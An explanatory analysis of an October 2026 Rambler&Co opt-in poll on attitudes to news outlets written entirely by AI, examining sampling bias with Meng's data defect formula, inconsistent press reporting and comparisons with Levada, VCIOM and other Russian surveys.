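# The October 2026 Rambler poll on news outlets written entirely by AI

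## What the poll asked and what people answered

In late October 2026, the Russian media company Rambler&Co asked visitors to its websites how they would react to a news outlet in which artificial intelligence (AI) writes every text. More than 2,000 people answered. About 37% said they would not read such an outlet, and 11% said their trust in it would grow. 17% were neutral, and 14% said they would be surprised but find it normal for the modern world. The poll also asked what AI might be good for in the media, which kinds of text people would entrust to it, and whether its use should expand.

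AI here means a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text on request. Newsrooms already use such programs to work faster and to help with editing. In a fully AI-written outlet, AI writes every text, but people may still do other work. One such outlet might have human oversight, meaning that editors check and correct each article before publication and take responsibility for it. Another might publish whatever the model produces. A reader could reasonably accept the edited outlet and refuse the unedited one, but the reported answers to the poll's main question do not separate the two cases.

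### Rambler&Co, Sber and the AI portal

Rambler is a Russian internet portal that started about thirty years ago as a way to find information online and later grew into a media business. In 2020, EWDN's article *Sber completes full acquisition of online media and entertainment group Rambler* described Rambler&Co as a holding company with more than 30 media assets and services and a monthly audience of 66 million people. These included the Rambler portal, the news sites Lenta.ru and Gazeta.Ru, the sports site Championat and the blogging platform LiveJournal.

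Sber, the state-controlled financial and technology company formerly called Sberbank, bought 46.5% of Rambler in August 2019, another 8.5% in July 2020, and the remaining 45% from the billionaire Alexander Mamut later that year. However, the companies that formally publish the news sites belong to a separate structure, according to State Media Monitor's *Rambler&Co* (2026). Corporate records from November 2020 show that OOO Medianna, a firm belonging to Sergei Shishkin, held slightly more than 80% of the media operating company, while the head company that Sber controls held a little less than 20%. This structure was used because Russian law limits foreign ownership of a media founder, and non-residents then held more than 40% of Sber's own capital.

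State Media Monitor could not confirm that this split still holds in 2026 or establish who now directs the sites' editorial decisions, so in August it removed Rambler&Co from its dataset of state media. It added that the removal was not a sign of greater editorial independence, and pointed to the dismissal of Lenta.ru's editor-in-chief in 2014 and the censorship that the site's journalists described in 2022. Sber owns the wider Rambler group, but the current ownership of the group's news publishers is uncertain.

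The tie to Sber is easier to see in the products. On 8 October 2026, two weeks before the poll, the Rambler portal launched an AI assistant that runs on GigaChat, Sberbank's language model. CNews reported in *«Рамблер» запустил единого ИИ-помощника с полноценной мультиагентной системой «под капотом»* (2026) that the assistant works on the home page, in search, and inside news items and articles. An AI digest of the day's main stories takes up the centre of the home page. Readers can click prompts next to a story, such as "What does this mean for me?" or "In short", and then ask their own questions. Anna Ivanova, then the portal's executive director, described this as a model in which "editorial expertise and AI work together".

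Two weeks later, on 22 October, Ivanova became general director of Rambler Internet Holding. Sarafanova (2026), in *Анна Иванова назначена генеральным директором «Рамблер интернет-холдинга»*, describes the company as combining the "LLM portal" Rambler, its services and LiveJournal. Its exact relation to the media holding is unclear. The portal and LiveJournal were both on the 2020 list of Rambler&Co's assets, and earlier in October Ivanova also headed Rambler&Co's department of content and technology. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Анна Иванова назначена генеральным директором "Рамблер интернет-холдинга"* (2026) mentions only her former post at the portal and does not say whether she kept the other. It quotes Tatyana Dobrokhvalova, a senior vice-president of Sber, who praised the portal for letting users ask for answers they once had to search for. The internet company and the media holding are probably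 parts of one group, with overlapping managers and both backed by Sber, but the sources cited here do not give the shareholdings that would confirm this.

Sber and Rambler&Co have also polled Russians about AI together, as TASS reported in *One in four Russians use AI in daily life*. All of this gives Rambler&Co a commercial stake in the subject of its own poll. Some results suit the company, especially the majority in favour of AI under human control, which is close to how Ivanova describes the portal. But the company also released the much less favourable finding that 37% would refuse to read an outlet written entirely by AI.

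### The sample and the published answers

The poll ran on the sites of the media holding Rambler&Co from 23 to 29 October 2026, according to Kommersant's *Rambler&Co* (2026), the first of three press reports on it. Kommersant, a Russian business daily, had the poll data and published its short report on the evening of 2 November. Within the hour, the marketing news site Sostav.ru retold that report in *37% россиян не будут читать СМИ, если все тексты в нем будет писать ИИ* (2026), adding no evidence of its own. The next day, the technology site CNews published *Исследование Rambler&Co: как россияне относятся к ИИ в медиа* (2026), which draws on material from Rambler&Co's representatives. Kommersant and CNews therefore each got their information from the company separately.

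Kommersant describes the sample only as "more than 2,000 internet users". It does not name the sites that carried the questionnaire, which matters a little because football readers and political news readers may feel differently about AI. It is also impossible to tell how many respondents had already come across the new assistant on the portal.

This was an opt-in survey, meaning that anyone who chose to respond could do so. In a probability sample, by contrast, researchers draw people at random, so every member of the population has a known chance of being asked. A margin of error, the range within which chance alone would move a result (usually at 95% confidence), applies to random samples. Rambler&Co's percentages describe the people who answered, and applying them to Russians in general requires further argument. Sostav.ru put "37% of Russians" in its headline without making that argument.

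The table sets out the published answers.

| Question | Answer | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a fully AI-written outlet | Would not read it | 37% | Kommersant |
| | Neutral | 17% | Kommersant |
| | Surprised, but would find it normal for the modern world | 14% | Kommersant |
| | Would trust it more | 11% | Kommersant |
| Main potential benefit of AI for the media | No spelling or punctuation errors | 63% | CNews |
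| | More interesting visuals | 12% | CNews |
| | More time for investigations and reportage | 12% | CNews |
| | Better personal recommendations | 9% | CNews |
| | Faster preparation and delivery of news | 4% | CNews |
| Formats that people could entrust to AI | Instructions and explainer cards | 27% | Kommersant |
| | Headlines | 21% | Kommersant |
| | Sports news | 20% | Kommersant |
| | Breaking Russian and international news | 10% | Kommersant |
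| Further development of AI in the media | Support it, with human control | 56% | Kommersant |

### The missing fifth

The four answers on the fully AI-written outlet add up to 79%, and rounding could explain at most two of the missing 21 points. About one respondent in five, more than 400 people, gave some other answer or none. Neither Kommersant nor Sostav.ru explains how they responded.

The missing answer accounts for 21% of respondents, a larger group than any except the 37% who refused, so its absence affects how readers interpret the headline figure. If the answer was something like "I would read it less often", then 58% of respondents reacted badly, and the poll found a clear majority against such outlets. If it was "hard to say", then 37% would stay away, 42% (17, 14 and 11 together) gave one of the milder or friendlier answers, and the poll found a roughly even split with many undecided.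 Both possibilities fit the published numbers. The 42% is itself a mixed group, because a person who is neutral about an outlet might not read it.

All of these answers are what people say they would do, rather than what they have been observed doing. Respondents also knew from the question that AI wrote the text, which readers may not know in ordinary life. Readers who want to avoid AI texts need a way to identify them, such as an AI label, a notice that AI wrote a text or helped to write it. An interview with Ivanova on AI in the media, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Как трансформируется медиабизнес в эпоху ИИ* (2026), has such a label on the one-minute summary above the text, which is marked as coming from a neural network.

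### All the texts, or some of them?

The press reports disagree about what the main question was. Kommersant says in its opening sentence that respondents would not read an outlet if AI wrote all of its texts. CNews describes a question about how people would react if texts from a neural network appeared in their favourite outlet. That could include a newspaper that starts to run a few AI-written weather reports but is still mostly the one its readers chose. Kommersant's version covers only outlets with no human writers, and these need not be anyone's favourite.

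Kommersant's wording also varies. Its headline refers to media "with texts from AI", without the "all", and further down it describes the poll as being about texts created with the help of neural networks, which could include an article that a journalist wrote and a program tidied up. If respondents saw the mildest of these versions, a 37% refusal would show much stronger opposition to AI than if they saw the strictest.

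The two accounts are compatible if Rambler&Co asked something like "How would you react if AI wrote all the texts in your favourite outlet?" and each newsroom reported a different part of the question. This is a guess without the questionnaire, but one of the answers gives it some support. Respondents who say their trust in an outlet would *grow* must already have some trust in it, which makes more sense for a publication they read than for an unknown new one. Kommersant's "all the texts" is the more specific wording, and Sostav.ru copied it, so most people will have seen that version.

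If the question did ask about people's favourite outlet, the 37% were more or less threatening to give up a publication they like, which is harder than ignoring one they have never opened. The poll would then be of little use to a publisher who plans to launch a new AI-written site.

### What the 63% chose

According to CNews, 63% of respondents said the main potential benefit of AI for the media was the complete elimination of spelling and punctuation errors. This is the largest figure in the poll. The other four answers received 12, 12, 9 and 4%, so the five shares add up to exactly 100%. This suggests that each respondent could pick only one answer, because the total would almost certainly have exceeded 100% if people could pick several.

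Kommersant first mentions correct language as the main potential benefit, then writes that 63% of respondents stated that such texts contain no punctuation or spelling errors. Within an hour of the first report, Sostav.ru had dropped the first part and written that 63% of those interviewed believe AI-written texts are free of errors. This turned a choice among benefits into a belief about facts. Someone who thinks AI makes plenty of mistakes, but sees even less use for it in investigations or recommendations, could choose spelling as the best of several poor options. Sostav.ru's wording would count that person among those who believe AI-written texts are free of errors.

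The total of 100% also leaves no room for an answer such as "I see no benefit", or at least none that drew more than a rounding error. People who would refuse to read a fully AI-written outlet had to choose a benefit or skip the question. Correct spelling is probably the easiest benefit for them to concede, since word processors have corrected spelling for decades and conceding it doesn't imply that AI can do journalism. The 63% may therefore include a good deal of scepticism about AI, and it would be a mistake to treat the 63% as friendly to AI and the 37% as hostile.

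Speed came last, with 4%, which is a little surprising because faster work is one of the main things newsrooms want from AI. But respondents could choose only one answer, so the figure means that 4% put speed first, and the other 96% may still think it useful. The 12% who chose more time for investigations and reportage were arguably choosing a kind of speed too, with the saved hours going to journalists.

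### Formats, fears and human control

Among the formats that people could entrust to AI, instructions and explainer cards came first with 27%, and breaking Russian and international news got 10%. Headlines and sports news fell in between. Part of this order looks sensible, because instructions follow a set pattern and a match report starts from a score that anyone can check, whereas breaking news often rests on unconfirmed facts. Headlines fit this explanation less well, because they are the part of an article that most people see, so a small mistake there can mislead more readers than one in the tenth paragraph. Perhaps respondents were willing to entrust headlines to AI because they are short.

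Kommersant does not say whether respondents could name one format or several, and this affects how low the numbers are. If they could name only one, 27% is the share who thought instructions the *most* suitable, and many of the others may have been happy to see AI write them too. If they could name several, nearly three quarters declined to trust AI even with instructions, which would be a remarkable degree of distrust. The four shares add up to 78%, which fits a single-choice question with some answers left out of the report, but does not rule out that respondents could name several. Because of this uncertainty, the 10% figure for breaking news does not show that 90% of respondents oppose having AI write it.

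Rambler&Co also asked what people fear from AI in the media, as CNews notes in its introduction, but neither Kommersant's report nor Sostav.ru's includes any of the answers. Readers of those two reports learn what respondents liked about AI, but not whether the 37% expected invented facts, dull writing, propaganda or lost jobs. Their reasons matter because an editor can do something about invented facts but can do very little for a reader who objects to machine writing as such.

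Finally, 56% supported the further development of AI in the media with human control. The published figures are consistent with the idea that people who refuse a fully AI-written outlet would accept one if an editor checked its texts, but they do not establish it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents (56 minus 42) supported AI under human control without giving one of the three milder answers on the fully AI-written outlet. They must have come from the 37% who would not read it or from the missing 21%, and the missing group is large enough to include them all.

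The phrase "human control" is also vague. It could mean an editor who reads every line before publication or a manager who checks a sample of texts once a month, and respondents could interpret it either way. They also didn't have to have a fully AI-written outlet in mind. Someone who wants AI to check spelling while journalists do the writing could support its further development, and may well have been among the 63%. Rambler&Co had touched on similar questions in August, in a survey of readers and journalists that CNews reported in *Исследование Rambler&Co и «ШУМ»* (2026).

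## What a survey of website visitors can show

Sostav.ru and CNews both applied the poll to the whole country. Sostav.ru wrote "37% of Russians", and CNews put "Russians" in its headline, although its text says that Rambler&Co asked internet users. In July, CNews had also used a headline about "89% of Russians" for another Rambler&Co poll of internet users. Kommersant reported the figure as 37% "of those surveyed". A survey of site visitors reliably describes the whole country only if the people who answered resemble those who did not.

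### The margin of error

Suppose Rambler&Co had drawn 2,000 Russians at random and 37% of them had given this answer. The margin of error at 95% confidence would then be

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 2,000) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points either way. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true share, and here it is about 1.1 points. Roughly 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the true share would probably lie between 35% and 39%.

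This calculation depends on the random draw. In a random sample, only chance can make the result wrong, and its effect shrinks as the sample grows. But if visitors volunteer, and those who dislike AI are keener to answer questions about it, the result will be too high, however many people answer. Kommersant and Sostav.ru give no margin of error for the poll, which is sensible, because the 2.1-point figure assumes a random sample and the poll didn't use one.

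The simple formula slightly understates the error even for a careful survey. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, interviewed 1,615 adults in their homes in March 2025, in 137 municipalities across 50 regions. Its *Sources of information* gives an error of up to 3.4 points for shares near 50%, while the formula above gives 2.4 for that sample size. The difference probably arises because Levada interviewed people in clusters. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so clustered interviews provide less information than the same number scattered at random.

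### An error formula for self-selected samples

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that covers samples without a lottery:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the sample's result minus the true result for the population. The term f is the share of the population that answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary. If 37% of the population would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, σ is √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 0.48. The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and holding the opinion being measured.

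The derivation assigns each person in the population two numbers. R is 1 if the person answered the survey, G is 1 if the person would refuse the outlet, and each is 0 otherwise. The sample's result is the average of R × G divided by f, the average of R. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives the formula, which is an algebraic identity and so holds for any sample, random or not.

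In a random sample, ρ, the correlation between whether people are in the sample and how they would answer, is zero on average, and its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the population. It can be larger when people choose whether to take part.

To apply the formula to the Rambler&Co poll, three numbers have to come from assumption: a population of 100 million internet users, exactly 2,000 respondents, and a correlation of 0.0005. The population figure is a round one, though a number of that order is reasonable for a country in which 92% of households were online in 2025, according to the Higher School of Economics's *Интернет стал нормой жизни россиян* (2026). The correlation is purely illustrative. With these values f is 0.00002, √((1 − f) / f) is about 224, and

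0.0005 × 224 × 0.48 ≈ 0.054

In this example, the poll's 2,000 answers have an error of about 5.4 points, the same as the standard error of a random sample of about 80 people.

Even a correlation as small as the assumed 0.0005 would raise the poll's result from 37% to 42%. Of the 100 million users, 37 million would refuse the outlet and 63 million would not. With this correlation, about 23 of every million refusers answer the poll, compared with 18 of every million others, so 848 of the 2,000 respondents are refusers. The table gives the results for other correlations, with the other assumptions unchanged.

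| Assumed correlation | Refusers who answer, per million | Others who answer, per million | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 1.1 points | 2,000 |
| 0.00025 | 21.5 | 19.1 | 2.7 points | 320 |
| 0.0005 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 5.4 points | 80 |
| 0.001 | 25.8 | 16.6 | 10.8 points | 20 |

In the 0.0005 row, refusers are about 25% more likely to answer than other people. That seems plausible for a questionnaire about AI on a news site, since people annoyed by AI in journalism have a reason to click. Enthusiasts have a reason to click too, and if they are more likely to answer than refusers, ρ is negative and the poll understates refusal. If the poll published a figure of 37%, the true figure could be about 32% if refusers were more eager to answer, or about 42% if enthusiasts were.

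For the 2016 American presidential election, Meng used a large survey of voters to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The value cannot be applied directly to the Rambler&Co poll. When so few people answer and 37% would refuse, a correlation of +0.005 would mean an error of 54 points, with refusers making up 91% of respondents, and −0.005 is mathematically impossible. Meng warns about such limits, and they are a good reason to use a much smaller value here.

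The formula can also make population size look more important than it is. If the correlation stays at 0.0005, the error is 4.4 points for a population of 66 million and 5.4 points for 100 million. But visitors' behaviour doesn't keep the correlation constant. If refusers are 25% more likely to answer than others, the poll result is 42% for either population.

The result is also 42% whether 2,000 people answer or 200,000, but with 200,000 answers the usual margin of error would shrink to 0.2 points around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), attributes the paradox to error bars that cover only sampling error when they should cover the total error.

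Researchers can't calculate ρ from the poll alone, because it has no data on people who didn't answer. After an election, they can calculate ρ by comparing a poll with the official count, but there is no official count of Russians who would refuse to read an AI-written newspaper.

### The 482,000 visitors of 2025

Rambler&Co ran a far larger survey of its visitors the year before. *Будущее в дискурсе медиа и установках общества* (2025) is a presentation by Rambler&Co and PR News on how Russians and Russian media think about the future. The survey half was an online poll on Rambler&Co's sites from 31 July to 14 August 2025. The method slide defines the population as "the audience aged 18 to 65", and the next slide gives 482,000 users of the company's sites, 52% of them men.

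The heading above that number is *охват*, or "reach", which in advertising usually means how many people saw something, so it is unclear whether 482,000 people answered the questions or only saw them. If they all answered, the simple formula would give a margin of error below 0.2 points, but that precision would apply only to those visitors. Women outnumber men in Russia, so a group that is 52% male differs from the country's population, and the age range leaves out everyone over 65.

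The method slides don't mention weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Levada weights its data by sex, age and education within each type of settlement and each federal district. Kommersant doesn't mention weighting for the October 2026 poll and gives neither the age nor the sex of the respondents, so outsiders cannot weight the results themselves. Weighting would help only partly. It can correct the share of pensioners in the sample, but pensioners who fill in a questionnaire about AI on a news site may still think differently from those who don't.

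The conclusion slides extend the findings from the "audience aged 18 to 65" to "society", which they describe as tired of complexity and uncertainty. The presentation also treats changes since 2024 as changes in what people think. For example, the share who expected the future to arrive in 500 years fell from 33% to 27%, which the slide presents as a sign that the future feels closer. With samples this large, a six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But it could well reflect a different mix of visitors, since a site can gain and lose readers in a year, and the slides do not compare the two groups of respondents.

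### Online readers and everyone else

Levada's surveys give some idea of how far visitors to news sites differ from the population. Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026) reported that 72% of respondents in the poll of 18 to 26 March 2026 read news online at least once a week. Asked for their main sources, 61% named television, 38% social media, 27% online publications and 25% channels on the messaging app Telegram. They could evidently name several, since the shares add up to far more than 100%. Most Russians go online for news, but only about a quarter rely on the kind of site that Rambler&Co owns.

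That quarter is not typical. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* reports that, in the same March data, people who got their news online or on social media were more often young, highly educated, well-off and critical of Vladimir Putin. Television viewers were more often older, poorer, less educated and supportive of him.

The June figures separate online publications from social media. Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июне 2026 года* (2026) puts the audience of online publications at 25% of all respondents, 32% of those aged 25 to 39, 32% of those with higher education and 40% of Muscovites. Another 24% of respondents watched television news and used no internet source. The overall results were about the same in July, when Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года*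 (2026) again put the audience of online publications at a quarter of respondents.

The poll on Rambler&Co's sites could hardly reach the 24% who get their news from television alone. The question would also have meant something different to them, because a pensioner who never opens a news site will not read one written entirely by AI, whatever they think of AI. Taken literally, the headline's "37% of Russians would not read it" would be too low, because most Russians do not use online publications for news, whoever writes them.

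Population surveys have their own problems. The analytical website Re: Russia cites a 2026 figure from the pollster FOM that 47% of Russians named television as their main source of news, 14 points below Levada's March result. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and differences in question wording or in the rules about naming several sources may explain some of it. These surveys also depend on people agreeing to be interviewed. Even so, Levada tries to reach Russians who would never have seen Rambler&Co's questionnaire.

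### What the answers measure

Meng's formula deals only with who answers and assumes that the answers can be trusted, so that someone who says they would vote for a candidate is inclined to. This assumption is shaky for the Rambler&Co question because it asks people to imagine something that many of them have probably never knowingly read. The published wording mentions no subject or price, so one respondent may picture a free site with football results and another a page of invented political news.

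The answer options mix behaviour ("would not read it") with attitudes ("would trust it more"), and "neutral" could refer to either. "Surprised, but would find it normal for the modern world" combines a feeling with a judgement, so a person who finds such an outlet normal but isn't surprised has to pick another answer.

A reader might trust the outlet less but still read it, perhaps for the weather or because it is free, as people commonly do with newspapers. None of the four published answers fits this reader. They could not truthfully say that they would stop reading, that they are neutral, or that their trust would grow. If they were surprised, they could say so, but that answer would hide their loss of trust. The unreported 21% may include an answer such as "I would trust it less". If it does not, these readers had to choose between an answer that overstates their objection and one that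 hides it.

The answers also overlap, since someone can be surprised by the outlet and refuse to read it. If respondents could pick only one answer, the poll recorded the reaction that came first or felt strongest.

The four answers therefore do not form a scale from hostile to friendly, so it makes little sense to average them or to compare 37% opposed with 11% in favour. The 11% whose trust would grow should be compared with the share whose trust would fall, but neither Kommersant nor Sostav.ru gives that figure. Rambler&Co could have avoided the problem by asking separately whether people would read the outlet more, as much, less or not at all, and whether they would trust it more, as much or less. It could then have counted the readers who distrust the outlet but read it anyway, who matter a good deal to a publisher thinking of replacing its writers.

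### What the poll is good for

The poll still has an advantage over a survey of the whole population, because it reached people on news sites. About a quarter of Levada's respondents use online publications, so a survey of 1,600 Russians would include only about 400 of them. Rambler&Co heard from more than 2,000 visitors to its own sites, and a company deciding what to put on those sites has more reason to ask them than people who watch only television. But even as a sample of Rambler&Co's readers, the sample is self-selected, and 400 randomly chosen readers would be better than 2,000 volunteers if the correlation were close to the one in the worked example.

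Opt-in surveys are more reliable when they compare answers within one sample. If AI enthusiasts were especially keen to respond, they would probably raise both the share willing to entrust instructions to AI and the share willing to entrust breaking news to it. Both figures would be too high, but their order could still be right.

A ranking in the poll holds among all readers unless response rates differed enough between groups to reverse it. Instructions got 27% and breaking news 10%. For the two to be equally popular among all readers, people who named instructions would have to be 2.7 times as likely to answer the poll as people who named breaking news, and there is no obvious reason for such a difference. On the main question, readers who would refuse the outlet would have to be about 3.4 times as likely to respond as those whose trust would grow for the two groups to be equal in size.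 That is possible, because angry people do respond to online polls, but it is much more than the 25% difference that moved the main figure by five points. Headlines and sports news, at 21% and 20%, are too close to rank.

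## What other surveys of Russians found

Two months before the October poll, Rambler&Co asked visitors to its sites about AI in the media, and a majority preferred human writing. Other surveys of Russians from 2025 and 2026 cover AI in government, advertising, art and internet search. Most do not cover news outlets, but they help show whether people who refuse a fully AI-written outlet object to AI in general or only to this use of it.

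### The August survey of readers and young journalists

Rambler&Co is the main information partner of SHUM, a national prize for young people in media and journalism. In August 2026 the two published a joint survey of more than 2,500 internet users, who answered on Rambler&Co's sites, and 111 young journalists. CNews reported that 55% of the internet users would rather read texts written by a person, while 45% were interested in the "handwriting", or style, of a neural network.

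Respondents were also asked which uses of AI in content they found acceptable. Infographics and explanatory diagrams came first with 24%, followed by short news items and digests (14%), photographs and illustrations (11%) and video (7%). Another 44% would accept AI only in administrative work. The shares add up to 100%, which again suggests a single-choice question, so some people who chose diagrams may have been equally happy with AI-written news briefs. The order resembles October's, when explainers also came first and breaking news did poorly, but this is only modest confirmation because two opt-in surveys on the same sites can share the same bias.

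Of the 111 journalists, 82% used AI in their work in some way and 8% refused to on principle. The same share, 82%, thought AI could add to a media worker's efforts but not replace the person, and 9% expected to be replaced soon. Most (73%) said they always check and filter what AI produces, though this is also the answer expected of a careful journalist. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 82% would be about seven points, and young journalists connected with a prize may not be typical of the profession.

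Among the journalists who used AI, 68% used it for texts, 16% for social media pictures and 7% for photographs. Using AI for texts could include asking it to shorten a paragraph as well as having it write an article. In September, CNews's *Поиск вместо копирайтинга* (2026) reported on a survey by Pressfeed, a service that connects journalists with companies' experts. Nearly 70% of journalists in that survey used AI as their main tool for working with information, and finding information had overtaken writing as its main use.

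CNews introduced the August results by claiming that the wider audience is slower to accept AI than journalists are. The survey can't really establish this, because the journalists described what they do at work and the readers described what they like to read. CNews also wrote that readers are more tolerant of AI pictures than of AI texts, but this is true only if infographics count as pictures, since photographs and illustrations got 11% from readers and short news items got 14%.

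### Why 55%, 44% and 37% can all be right

In August, 55% preferred human writing and 44% wanted to keep AI to administrative work. In October, 37% would not read an outlet written entirely by AI. The questions measure different strengths of objection, so the October figure could be lower even if opinion had not softened.

Among 100 such readers, 37 might refuse to read an outlet written entirely by AI, and another 18 might prefer human writing but read the outlet anyway. Asked in August which they prefer, all 55 would choose the human. Asked about acceptable uses, the 37 refusers and seven of the other 18 would choose administrative work only, for a total of 44. Wording alone could therefore explain the whole difference. It is unclear whether it did, because the mix of visitors may also have changed, and Rambler&Co did not report asking the same people all three questions.

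The August preference question probably inflated the share who chose human writing. Its two answers add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as indifferent to who wrote a text, whereas 17% were neutral in October. The 55% who chose human writing also includes people with a very mild preference, because respondents only had to say which they would "rather" read. The 45% who chose AI writing is just as hard to interpret, since some may be curious about how a machine writes without wanting a whole newspaper written by one.

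The 44% is in one way the strictest of the three figures, because people who accept AI only in administration have turned down diagrams and illustrations as well as articles. But it is milder than October's refusal, because these respondents gave an opinion about how newsrooms should work and did not say they would stop reading. The published totals do not prove that most of the 44% also preferred human writing, though that seems natural to assume. In principle, all of them could belong to the 45% who were curious about AI's style.

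If October's missing 21% answered negatively, the total against such outlets would be 58%, close to August's 55%. The similarity makes it slightly more likely that they did, though two different questions can easily give similar numbers by chance.

### The tasks people keep for themselves

VCIOM, a state-owned pollster, asked Russians in May 2026 which tasks they would leave to AI. www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power* reports that 77% of 1,600 adults opposed AI in matters of love, 73% opposed its advice on faith and 59% did not want it to take part in governing the country. But 61% were willing to let it forecast the weather and detect financial crime, and 58% to let it find fraud in benefit claims.

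www1.ru describes the respondents as adult Russians. VCIOM's *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* (2026) is more exact and describes an online survey of internet users. Its questions repeat those of the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. VCIOM's *Opinion Monitoring* (2026), a digest from earlier in the year, explains how the pollster's online surveys normally work. Interviewers ring randomly generated mobile numbers for a daily telephone survey and recruit some of the people they reach into an online panel. VCIOM then weights the panel's answers by each person's chance of selection and by social and demographic traits.

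If the May survey followed this procedure, it used a probability sample. VCIOM gives a maximum sampling error of 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points for such surveys, and the formula for a simple random sample gives about 2.5 for 1,600 people. Refusals may still bias the survey's results, but those results are better evidence about Russian internet users than anything from Rambler&Co's sites.

None of the tasks in these results is journalism, so placing a newspaper among them takes some guesswork. Ksenia Demina of VCIOM said that people set tighter limits where they expect sincerity and personal involvement, and react more mildly where they see AI as a reliable technical tool. On that basis, a table of football results is closer to a weather forecast, and a personal column to advice on faith. Breaking news is harder to place, because most readers aren't looking for sincerity but do want someone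 to have checked the story.

The reports also differ on how much of each task people would hand over to AI. According to www1.ru, people would "entrust" tasks to it, while TASS says 61% believe AI should play a significant role. A forecaster can give AI a significant role and still sign the forecast. The October poll went further and asked about an outlet in which AI writes *all* the texts, so a person could consistently support AI in most of VCIOM's technical tasks and still refuse the outlet.

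General feelings about AI poorly predict which uses people will accept. TASS reports that 25% of respondents in Russia and 50% in the United States worry about the use of AI in daily life, yet 59% and 60%, respectively, rejected its use in government.

VCIOM's *Этика искусственного интеллекта* (2026), published in July, found that 67% of Russians thought AI belongs only in some areas of life, 19% wanted it everywhere and 9% opposed its use in principle. Despite rapid progress in AI, these figures had hardly changed since 2023, when they were 67%, 18% and 11%.

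If Rambler&Co's visitors resemble VCIOM's respondents, and everyone who opposes AI in principle would also refuse a fully AI-written outlet, then the 9% who oppose AI in principle would account for nine of the 37 points in October's result. The other 28 points would come from people who accept some uses of AI but do not want it to write a whole newspaper. Rambler&Co's visitors may well differ from VCIOM's respondents, but principled opponents would have to be about four times as common among the visitors to account for all the refusals.

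### What people think after using AI

The commercial research company ROMIR and the School of Communications at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, run a yearly study of how Russians see information technology. The first wave, *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* (2024), combined an analysis of a million messages from social media and online news with a standardised online survey. For the second, the researchers went back to 81.2% of the earlier respondents, according to ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic*.

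The share of AI users rose from 27.3% to 39.2% between the two waves, and the share of regular users rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Most of the respondents were the same in both waves, so these increases are less likely than changes between Rambler&Co's surveys to reflect a different mix of people. The fifth who dropped out may still have differed from those who stayed.

Andrey Milekhin, ROMIR's president, said that more people had become convinced from their own experience that AI is worse than humans at creative work and at producing new ideas. Part of this increase may have occurred because more people had used AI. If a third of users were disappointed in both waves, disappointed users would still rise from about 9% to 13% of all respondents. Still, the result does not support the idea that readers will accept AI-written articles once they have tried AI themselves.

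Estimates of how many Russians use AI vary widely. In October 2025, Sber and Rambler&Co surveyed 130,000 visitors to Rambler&Co's sites. TASS reported that one in four already used AI in daily life, regularly or occasionally, and another 13% were considering it. In July 2026, VCIOM found that 78% of internet users had used a neural network in the past year, according to RIA Novosti's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян использовали нейросети за последний год* (2026). Use certainly grew in those nine months, but hardly by that much. Some people who ask a chatbot one question a year may not count that as part of their daily life. Visitors to Rambler&Co's sites may also use AI less than other internet users, in which case they could also be more wary of AI-written news. Since questions about what people already do produced such different figures, an 18-point gap between two questions about hypothetical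 reading is not very surprising.

In the same survey, 75% of respondents treated AI's recommendations as advice that might be wrong, which may help explain how people can use AI without trusting it fully. Nearly half thought AI could not replicate human emotions, creativity, intuition or critical thinking. Sber released the results ahead of an AI conference, and its executive Alexander Vedyakhin stressed that Russians believe in AI's potential.

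### Advertising and art

Objections are stronger in some other kinds of media. In September 2026, the business daily Vedomosti reported in *Опрос: 77% россиян предпочитают рекламу без ИИ-контента* (2026) that 77% of Russians preferred advertising without AI content, while 92% expected to see more AI content. The headline does not name the pollster, and because the sample is unknown, the figure deserves less weight than VCIOM's. It also measures a preference, as August's 55% did. People rarely choose their advertisements, so preferring human-made ones requires no sacrifice and shows little about what they would give up to get them.

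The art survey came out in November. KION Music, a streaming service owned by the telecoms company MTS, ran it with Hi-Tech Mail, a technology news site owned by the internet company VK. CNews's *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents thought people in creative professions should not use AI tools in their work, and 60% believed that AI in creative work lowers society's cultural level. Acceptance varied by art form, from 33% for architecture and 32% for film down to 11% for literature and 10% for theatre. The low figure for literature may not reflect attitudes to AI-written news, since few people read a weather report as literature and October's respondents were far more willing to let AI write instructions.

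In the same survey, 93% wanted services to mark AI content, and half had trouble recognising AI-made music. VCIOM found 77% in favour of labels, up from 69% in 2023. This is probably a better estimate for the country, though VCIOM asked about products, images and decisions, not specifically about songs. Internet users surveyed by the communications agency Faves in June were more confident, with 70% saying they were good at telling AI content from human work, according to CNews's *Две трети россиян уверены, что смогут отличить ИИ-контент от творчества человека* (2026).

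### Trust in AI search answers

The results that seem to contradict the October poll most directly also come from Faves, which surveyed 1,509 internet users online in October 2026 about AI answers in search. CNews's *Россияне доверились искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reports that 68% trusted these answers, up from 43% a year earlier.

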